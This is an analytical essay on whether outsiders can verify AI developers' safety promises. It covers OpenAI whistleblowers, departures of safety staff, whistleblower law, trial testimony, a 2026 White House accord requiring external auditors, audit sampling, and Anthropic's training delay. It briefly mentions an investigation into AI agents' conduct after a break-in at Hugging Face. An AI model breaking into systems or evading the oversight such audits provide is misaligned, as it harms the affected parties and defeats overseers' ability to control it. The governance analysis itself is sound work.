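| Did the speaker see it? | Yes for his own team's resources, only partly for the whole company | Yes for the team's budget and refused requests, but not for spending elsewhere |
| Are there documents? | He published none | None at the time, but the New Yorker drew on internal documents in 2026 |
| Are other sources independent? | Much of the support came from people familiar with his own team | All of them described one team |
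| What did the speaker gain or risk? | He had lost an argument over resources and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he also risked a valuable relationship with OpenAI | Some had reason to resent the refusals, but they feared for their jobs or shares |
| How did the company answer? | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do | OpenAI later said the pledge covered the whole company, but gave no percentage |

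Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which he was in an excellent position to know. His claim that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" deserves less weight because it is a judgment about a large company, much of which he didn't run. In his reply, Altman conceded little that anyone could check, but he did not deny the shortage of computing power.

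Several anonymous accounts from one team are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose each account is three times as likely if OpenAI was starving safety research of computing power as if it wasn't. Six independent accounts would have a combined likelihood ratio of 3⁶, or 729, and would raise an observer's confidence that this was happening from 50% to 99.9%. But the team members probably heard the same explanations from the same managers. Even if OpenAI was keeping its promise, there might be a 10% chance that the whole team had misunderstood, perhaps because the computing power was going to other groups, and all six would then give the same mistaken account. The combined ratio therefore can't exceed 10, and the observer's confidence can't exceed 91%, however many team members come forward.

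Kahn's sources could share a mistake even if they didn't coordinate their accounts. Someone from finance, someone from the group that assigned chips to jobs, or internal records could have corrected it. The New Yorker's documents therefore added more than a seventh colleague would have.

Almost everyone with inside knowledge of OpenAI also has a conflict of interest. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a 2025 court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Achiam, an OpenAI witness, acknowledged under questioning in 2026 that he held more than $10 million of the company's equity, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Excluding all such people would leave few sources, so it makes more sense to give extra weight to statements that run against the speaker's interest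 and to details that others could confirm.

### Safety staff who leave

Departures are easier to observe than the reasons for them. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that of about 30 OpenAI employees who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 were left, a loss of nearly half, most or all of it within eight months. In a statement to Goldman, OpenAI defended its safety record without disputing the figure. However, Kokotajlo was a critic who had left OpenAI in April, and he decided which jobs counted as AGI safety. His count also left out anyone OpenAI had hired since.

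The figure means little without knowing what share of such people would have left in an ordinary year, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If that share were 30%, a deliberately high assumption, about six of the 30 would have left within eight months. The chance of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 600 if each person decided independently, so ordinary turnover is a poor explanation. But colleagues don't decide independently when their leaders resign and the company disbands their team, so the calculation shows only that something unusual had happened.

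Comparing the safety researchers' departure rate with that of OpenAI's other researchers over the same months would help explain why they left. If the others left at a similar rate, the cause was probably something that affected everyone, such as the turmoil after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. If only a tenth of the others left, the cause was more likely specific to safety work. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, although he said he couldn't speak for all of them. Rivals were also hiring. Some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, considered fears about AGI overblown, so managers who agreed with them might have let the safety group shrink without neglecting the safety of current products.

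Senior staff give a more detailed picture. Most of the entries below come from Obsolete.

| Person | Role | What happened | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | Left in May 2024 | Safety had come second to products |
| Aleksander Mądry | Head of Preparedness, the team for catastrophic risks | Moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 | OpenAI made no public announcement |
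| John Schulman | Co-founder and alignment lead | Left for Anthropic in August 2024 | None reported by Obsolete |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for AGI | Left in October 2024 | Publishing constraints, among other reasons |
| Lilian Weng | Safety lead | Left in November 2024, later joined a startup | None reported by Obsolete |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Mądry's successor | Moved to a healthcare team in 2025 | He wanted to return to hands-on work |

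Only Leike and Brundage publicly connected their exits to how OpenAI handled safety or its discussion of risk. The Preparedness team lost its head twice in nine months, but a count of departures would miss both changes because Mądry and Candela stayed at the company. Outsiders would learn more from a dated list of who holds each safety post. OpenAI would not give them one for its Safety Advisory Group, and its April 2025 Preparedness Framework described the group without naming its members.

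### Whom the law protects

An insider deciding whether to report a problem has to consider who is protected, which kinds of reports are covered, and who must receive them.

| Source of protection | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California labor law, extended by SB 53 | Any employee under California employment law | A breach of the law, including of SB 53 | Government agencies, or people in the company with authority over the matter |
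| SB 53's new provisions | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if it is legal | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority |
| EU whistleblower directive | People who work for or with a company in the EU, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | Authorities, including the AI Office, and the public as a last resort |
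| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers, and security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with authority |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Its most useful change is that an ordinary employee who reports a breach of a framework is now reporting a breach of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the same applies to misleading statements about a framework and to incidents that a company failed to report.

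Employees who warn about dangers that break no law have much narrower protection. The danger must come from a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for critical safety incidents. The definition could include everyone in information security or only a few people on one team.

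SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, although developers often hire them to find flaws in models by attacking them. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. The maximum state fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Employees can also sue for damages, and the burden of proof can shift to the company. Such lawsuits are likely to worry a large developer more than the fine.

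Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and inform the board every quarter, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know. Employers must remind staff of their rights in writing each year, and staff must acknowledge the notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe the report, which is a higher standard, so an employee could be entitled to use the channel and still be unprotected.

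The public sees little of what insiders report. Employees' reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The attorney general must publish anonymized totals every year starting in January 2027, so there is no official count yet. The attorney general's office also needs to be able to understand and test technical warnings, and it was hiring an AI expert to help, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

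In Europe, the AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 through which insiders can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation. It goes further than California's law by protecting some disclosures to the public, for example when authorities have failed to act. An employee in San Francisco could use the tool but probably could not rely on the directive against an American employer. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received.

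The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close several of these gaps. It would protect warnings about any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not have stopped a former employee from going to Congress. But the bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would not have covered Leike's post or Kokotajlo's interviews. It also falls short of the open letter's fourth principle for this reason.

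Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed it. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. Neither the bill nor the amendment had become law when they wrote in August.

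Companies can also promise to protect insiders who report concerns. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies that did so. Outsiders can check whether such a policy exists and whom it covers, but companies rarely disclose how many people have used it or what happened to them.

A case from January 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether these protections work. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing fits either retaliation or a genuine complaint that happened to come in the same month. Child-safety concerns would not normally meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so she could probably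 have used California's protections only if she had reason to think something unlawful was happening.

### What the courtroom added

Sworn testimony overcomes some of the obstacles that keep insiders silent. A court can order people to testify, and a private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse them from answering. Opposing lawyers can question them, and lying under oath is a crime. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, tried in Oakland in the spring of 2026, produced Kolter's account of the models his committee had delayed and much of what is known about earlier safety reviews. It also helped explain why the 2023 board found OpenAI so difficult to supervise.

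Tasha McCauley, who served on that board from 2018, testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, TechCrunch reported. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Outsiders could not have learned from a charter that the board might not be told about the company's most important product launch.

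McCauley and Murati held different positions, so their agreement about Altman's candor is better evidence than two accounts from one team. Their accounts aren't fully independent, because both were involved in the 2023 crisis. Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who had testified about India, also described how her AGI Readiness team ended. OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving the team. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work, so she left. Campbell had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. Outsiders could have compared the directors' biographies, but they could not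 have known whether the company had other jobs where the team's members could continue their work. According to the Mendocino Voice's summary, Campbell also learned at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would disband, but it had already disbanded that May. Campbell or the reporter may have confused the dates, and a reader would need the transcript to check.

Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom they paid $1,500 an hour, to assume that OpenAI's chief executive had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely claimed that none was needed. Schizer said that a board could not accept this, even if the model proved safe. His answer was an opinion about what a board should do, so it is not evidence that the release skipped a review.

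The trial covered safety only where it was relevant to Musk's claims. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Each side also chose its own excerpts from recorded depositions. OpenAI used Murati's and McCauley's to show that its leaders had believed they needed huge outside investment. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" and described the case as a contest over whom to believe.

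The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jurors were deciding Musk's legal claims about the charity, so their verdict doesn't show whether what the witnesses said about safety reviews was true.

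## External auditors under the September 2026 White House accord

The Musk trial produced sworn accounts of OpenAI's safety reviews, some given three years after the events. An outside auditor could read a review's records within months of a launch, without waiting for a lawsuit. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to hire such auditors. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

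The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All but xAI had made the 2023 commitments to the White House. Amazon and Microsoft made those commitments too, but did not sign the accord.

### What the companies promised

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intended) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not break into other systems.
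- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The last three are structural safety commitments. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, already had board committees for safety.

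The words "or evaluator" could matter a great deal, because a company could keep the third promise by hiring a firm that never reads the company's minutes. An auditor examines records and interviews staff to find out whether a company does what it claims. An evaluator in the AI industry usually tests models, and no test of a model would show whether a committee met before the launch.

The accord has no penalties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord's text leaves room for later legislation and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." A company that openly failed to hire an auditor would break only its promise, though one that lied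 about having an auditor might face lawsuits for deceiving consumers or investors.

The reported terms also do not require anyone to publish an audit. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the public learns of them only if the company releases them. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was also withholding its own rules for frontier AI.

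### Five deadlines

The September text gave no dates. On December 3, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC. Stan (2026) lists five deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Promise and deadline | What an outsider could confirm that day | What would stay unknown |
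|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety (December 31, 2026) | That the company has announced a team, and perhaps who leads it | The team's size and authority, and whether the company merely renamed an existing one |
| Hire an external auditor (December 31, 2026) | The auditor's name, if either side announces it | The fee, the records the auditor may see, and whether it may publish |
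| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls (December 31, 2026) | The roadmap and every date in it | Whether the planned controls would work |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls (January 31, 2027) | The text, if the company publishes it | Whether staff follow the standards |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance (January 31, 2027) | The committee's members, if the company lists them | Whether the committee met, what it read and what it asked managers to change |

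Eighteen promises are due on December 31, three from each of six companies. Only the six roadmaps have to be public, because the companies promised to announce them. For the other 12 promises, outsiders will depend on what each company decides to reveal.

The promise about the board committee is the weakest. According to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. A company whose committee didn't meet could still claim to have aimed for it, and a meeting that did take place would normally leave no public trace.

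The description of the auditor's task also changed between September and December. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. Under the December statement, the company hires an auditor "to monitor model safety," which could mean watching how models behave. The difference may be only loose drafting. Each company's contract with its auditor will determine what the auditor does, but the public may never see those contracts.

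Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet all five deadlines and never receive a finished audit. The order of the other dates makes this more important, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for them to audit. An auditor examining six months of records under those standards could not start writing conclusions until August 2027. The board committees are due to review compliance by the end of January, probably before anyone outside has tested how the new controls operate.

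### Design and operation

An audit can narrow the verification gap because the auditor sees records that the company has good reason to keep private. Safety committee minutes may describe unreleased products, and detailed test results may help an attacker. The auditor reads these records under a duty of confidentiality and publishes a specific conclusion, such as "the committee reviewed each of the ten launches we examined before any customer had access."

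The value of an auditor's conclusion depends first on what the auditor checked. Accountants who audit technology companies distinguish a control's design from its operation. The most familiar example is the SOC 2 report, which covers how firms such as cloud providers protect customer data. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three months to a year.

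Suppose a developer requires its safety committee to review every major model before release. To check the design of this control, an auditor would read the rule and find out whether anyone could launch a model without the committee's approval. The control is well designed if the launch software stays locked until the committee's secretary enters a code, and badly designed if a product manager can unlock the software by ticking a box marked "reviewed."

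To check operation, the auditor would compare the review date for each launch from the past six months with the date the first user gained access. This comparison would have exposed the launch of GPT-4 in India, where Microsoft deployed the model before the joint safety board had evaluated it. A design check might have missed it, because the board existed and was responsible for reviewing new models.

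A design check shows that a mechanism exists and could work, and an operation check shows that the company used it. Neither shows what effect it had, but an auditor could come closer to showing that by also reporting how many launches the committee delayed or changed, and what the committee asked for.

The first audits under the accord may cover only the design of controls, since controls that are a few weeks old have hardly any record of operation. A company could still truthfully announce that it had passed an independent audit. Readers can tell most quickly whether an audit covered only design by checking whether the auditor's opinion refers to a single date rather than a period. This may be difficult, because companies usually show SOC 2 reports only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential, and AI developers could treat their safety audits the same way.

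### The proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published eight months before the accord, gives a much more detailed plan for such audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of models, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and harms that emerge across society, such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check a company's claims in each area and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practices.

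Auditors would also examine the company as a whole. A test of one model can't show who was able to stop its release, and a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Auditors would therefore need access to governance records, staff, training processes and the inner workings of models. They would also need records of how the company allocates computing power, which would let them check a pledge like OpenAI's 20%. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

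The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. The auditors would list the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer held. For instance, a finding that a committee reviews every launch should lapse if the company abolishes that committee.

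The last column below applies the proposal's four levels of assurance to a release veto.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 | What it could establish about a release veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audits a particular system in a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | The best of existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI | The company's documents grant the veto |
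| 2 | Examines the whole company, with more confidential records and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The committee reviewed the launches in a sample |
| 3 and 4 | Takes progressively less for granted, until at level 4 it can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible | The company did not forge or withhold important records |

The accord does not specify an audit level, so a company could satisfy it with a level 1 audit. The proposal, however, recommends level 2 for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Higher levels cost more, but these companies are more likely to resist level 2 over the access it requires than over the price.

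Some contributors to the proposal work for organizations that assess AI systems or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they concede that nobody can yet provide the two highest levels, which makes their account of what auditors can do more credible.

### A sample of ten releases

An auditor with limited time will not read every file. Suppose a developer released 40 models and updates in a year, and four skipped the required safety review. The auditor picks ten of the 40 at random and checks those thoroughly.

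The chance that the first pick is a properly reviewed release is 36 out of 40. If it is, the chance for the second is 35 out of 39, and so on down to 27 out of 31 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives the chance of missing all four violations:

36/40 × 35/39 × … × 27/31 ≈ 0.30

The auditor would therefore have a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong at a company that skipped a tenth of its reviews. Larger samples reduce that chance considerably, but a single violation remains hard to find.

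| Releases sampled, out of 40 | Chance of missing all of four skipped reviews | Chance of missing a single skipped review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 75% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

If an observer initially thought the company was equally likely to have skipped four reviews or none, a clean sample of ten would raise their confidence that it had skipped none to 77%. That is useful evidence, but well short of what most people would understand by "passed an audit."

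The auditor can improve the odds of finding violations by choosing which releases to sample. Companies are most likely to skip a review when they are in a hurry, so the auditor might first identify the releases that managers rushed. If there were 12 of these, including all four that skipped review, any sample of ten would include at least two violations, because only eight of the 12 were reviewed.

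All of this assumes that the auditor has a complete list of releases. If the company supplies the list and leaves off the four that skipped review, the auditor will find nothing wrong, even after checking all 36 releases that remain. If there is a 50% chance that a company with four skipped reviews would leave them off, the chance of a clean sample of ten at such a company rises from 30% to 65%, and the observer's confidence after a clean sample falls from 77% to 61%.

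The omission may be honest. A company might list only "major" releases, or leave out limited trials, models that only its own staff use, and launches by partners, such as Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India.

An AI developer could leave releases out of the list it gives an auditor, much as a company that wants to look healthier might leave debts out of its accounts. Financial auditors look for missing debts in other records, such as payments the company made after the end of the year. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise compile a list of releases from server logs, billing records and the names under which customers call each model, then compare it with the developer's list. Server logs would be especially valuable because they could also reveal models used only inside the company. The audit report should state where the list of releases came from, because the size of a sample means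 little to readers who don't know what it was drawn from.

### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

Each company under the accord hires its own auditor, and an auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to overlook problems. Desai (2026), the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells AI assurance services and could gain from rules that favored established firms, but the question is a good one because the accord's reported terms do not create a body to license auditors or inspect their work.

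The history of financial auditing strongly supports the objection. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts that Andersen had failed to report. In 2020, it emerged that about €1.9 billion in cash reported by the German payments company Wirecard had probably never existed. EY had audited Wirecard for a decade, and for several years it had relied on a trustee's documents to confirm much of that cash instead of asking the bank directly. Those documents were only as reliable as the people who supplied them, and the same is true of a list of releases supplied by an AI developer.

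After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It moved the choice of auditor at listed companies from managers to a committee of independent directors, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work. Yet in 46% of the audits the board inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on at least one important matter. The board deliberately picks some of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

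The best evidence that payment matters comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

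The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a committee did its job. Still, the experiment suggests that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work, and governments can change both.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to the company, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The accord's signatories could, without any new law, have the independent board committee choose the auditor and set its fee. This would help less at a company where the committee's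 members are close to management.

### Scarce auditors and missing standards

Few firms are ready to do this work. Large accounting firms know how to test whether a company follows its procedures but have less experience with dangerous capabilities in AI models. Specialist groups such as METR know more about those capabilities but have less experience testing compliance and far fewer people. The December deadline gave six companies four weeks to find auditors, which favors firms the companies already know.

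Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms with different skills could form a consortium. An accounting firm might examine the minutes and the list of releases while a specialist group judges whether the committee had the right test results. This seems practical for the first few audits, though it does not create more specialists.

Auditors also lack a settled standard. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. Under the accord, each company must have its own "minimum internal standards" by January 31, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones. Until common standards exist, a company with a weak standard will find it easier to pass an audit than one with a demanding standard. An audit would still show whether a company followed its own standard, and publishing the standards would let outsiders judge how strict they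 are. But Homewood and colleagues' distinction applies here too, because an auditor can confirm that a company complies with an inadequate standard.

A successful audit could give false comfort if people take it to mean that a company's AI is safe. In February 2023, KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's accounts a clean opinion, and the bank failed two weeks later. An audit opinion concerns whether accounts are fairly stated, and many depositors probably didn't know how little they could learn from it about the risk of a bank run. An AI company's customers could make the same mistake if they saw only the auditor's name in a press release.

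Audits also catch deliberate wrongdoing less often than the public expects. *Occupational Fraud 2024* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2024) covers 1,921 cases of fraud at work. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and external audits 3%. These figures understate the value of audits because they leave out fraud that audits deterred. They are still a strong reason to keep employee reporting channels open alongside any audit, and to let auditors interview staff without a manager present.

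Audits can still be useful to outsiders, because an opinion that states its scope, level of assurance, period and sources gives them information that no other public evidence does. If the company discloses only that an audit took place, they learn little more than they did when it announced that it had hired an auditor.

### Access that developers have already granted

Some outsiders have had confidential access for years, on terms that varied widely. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some that developers never released, according to The Next Web. Developers often give it versions with reduced safety guardrails so it can look for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping to make biological weapons.

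The center's evaluations test what models can do, so they would not show whether a company followed its release procedure. Government evaluators also face outside pressure. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Their capacity is also limited. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that under one proposal for mandatory testing, a developer could release its model if the center didn't finish by a deadline, and that the center couldn't block a release in any case.

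METR has looked more closely at how companies operate, but it depends on their consent because it has no legal power to demand records. It tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in early 2023, then apparently had no comparable access for about a year. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication.

METR's 2026 inquiry at OpenAI followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The title, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), indicates that it covered the AI agents' conduct. Checking OpenAI's structural commitments would require answers to different questions, such as who saw the early warnings, who decided that the tests could continue and when the Safety and Security Committee found out. METR was able to publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI,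 which counts in favor of the arrangement. But an investigator invited in after an incident has no right to return and examine the next launch.

METR's two reviews at Anthropic, one subject to the company's veto and the other heavily redacted, show how much the right to publish matters. METR disclosed these terms, so readers could weigh its conclusions properly. An auditor under the accord should also disclose its terms, and a company that forbids this gives outsiders a reason to discount the audit.

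Placing evaluators permanently inside companies would go further. Dario Amodei proposed legislation to do this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would give the role to government evaluators, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An evaluator who is in the building every day can notice a launch that is missing from the company's list, or attend a safety committee's meeting instead of reading its minutes a year later.

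The nuclear industry has worked this way since the late 1970s. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The commission decides what they examine, publishes their inspection reports, and moves them to another site after some years so they don't grow too close to the staff. The plant's owner must give them immediate access, and federal rules forbid the staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

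## Whether outsiders could check Anthropic's announced training delay

Anthropic's latest safety promise, a training delay, would be fairly easy for an inspector stationed inside the company to check, but the public has little evidence to judge it by. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, training the model to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. In later stages, known as post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse dangerous requests.

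Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report, quotes a footnote stating that this research "will allow us to make up some (but far from all) of the delay."

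Anthropic's second promise, which it calls an experiment, is to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring the whole industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on safety. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to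 it as AI increasingly took over AI research. It would then postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of about four, though the ranges around both estimates are very wide.

The mathematician Häggström (2026) reached a similar order of magnitude with simpler arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of Claude separate us from AI that nobody can stop, one 14-day wait per generation would gain 84 days in total, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate.

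### What a broken promise would look like

| What Anthropic has said | If it is true | If it is false | Where the difference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model will not start before January | The chips intended for it do other work | They start on the new model in November or December | Records of the jobs each cluster ran |
| Only smaller-scale research continues | Researchers run many limited experiments | One "experiment" becomes the start of the full run | The size of each job, and whether the final model builds on it |
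| Nobody will use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days | Researchers and their AI agents use older models for that work | They use the new model immediately | Records of who used the model, and for what |

All of the evidence in the last column is inside Anthropic or at the companies that rent it computing power.

Outsiders also cannot measure how far the date of the training run moved, because Anthropic had not published the original date before it announced the delay. "From November to January" could describe anything from 32 days (November 30 to January 1) to 91 days (November 1 to January 31). Amodei's "at least six weeks" raises the minimum to 42 days.

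It isn't obvious when pretraining begins. Before a large run, developers train smaller models to test the data and settings, and they may test the full cluster for a few days. They can also continue pretraining an existing model instead of training a new one. Anthropic could start a long run in December, call it a test, and keep the resulting model.

The announcement could also be accurate but mean very little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. A delay caused by late chips or unfinished data would look the same to outsiders. To rule out these explanations, an outsider would need the schedule from before the decision and a record of who changed it and why.

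### Release dates

Model release dates are the easiest evidence to collect. Anthropic's announcements give them for eight models that were, at release, its strongest generally available models or close to it.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | 124 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 125 |
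| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |

The average interval is 85 days. Adding six weeks would make it 127 days, and two of the seven intervals were almost that long without any announced delay. Later releases are harder to compare, because from April 2026 Anthropic offered some of its strongest models, beginning with Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations.

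Even if Anthropic released models at regular intervals, outsiders could infer little about pretraining from the release dates. Anthropic doesn't generally announce whether a release comes from a new pretraining run or from further post-training of an older model. The time it spends on post-training and safety tests also varies, and it expects to make up part of the six-week delay through research done in the meantime.

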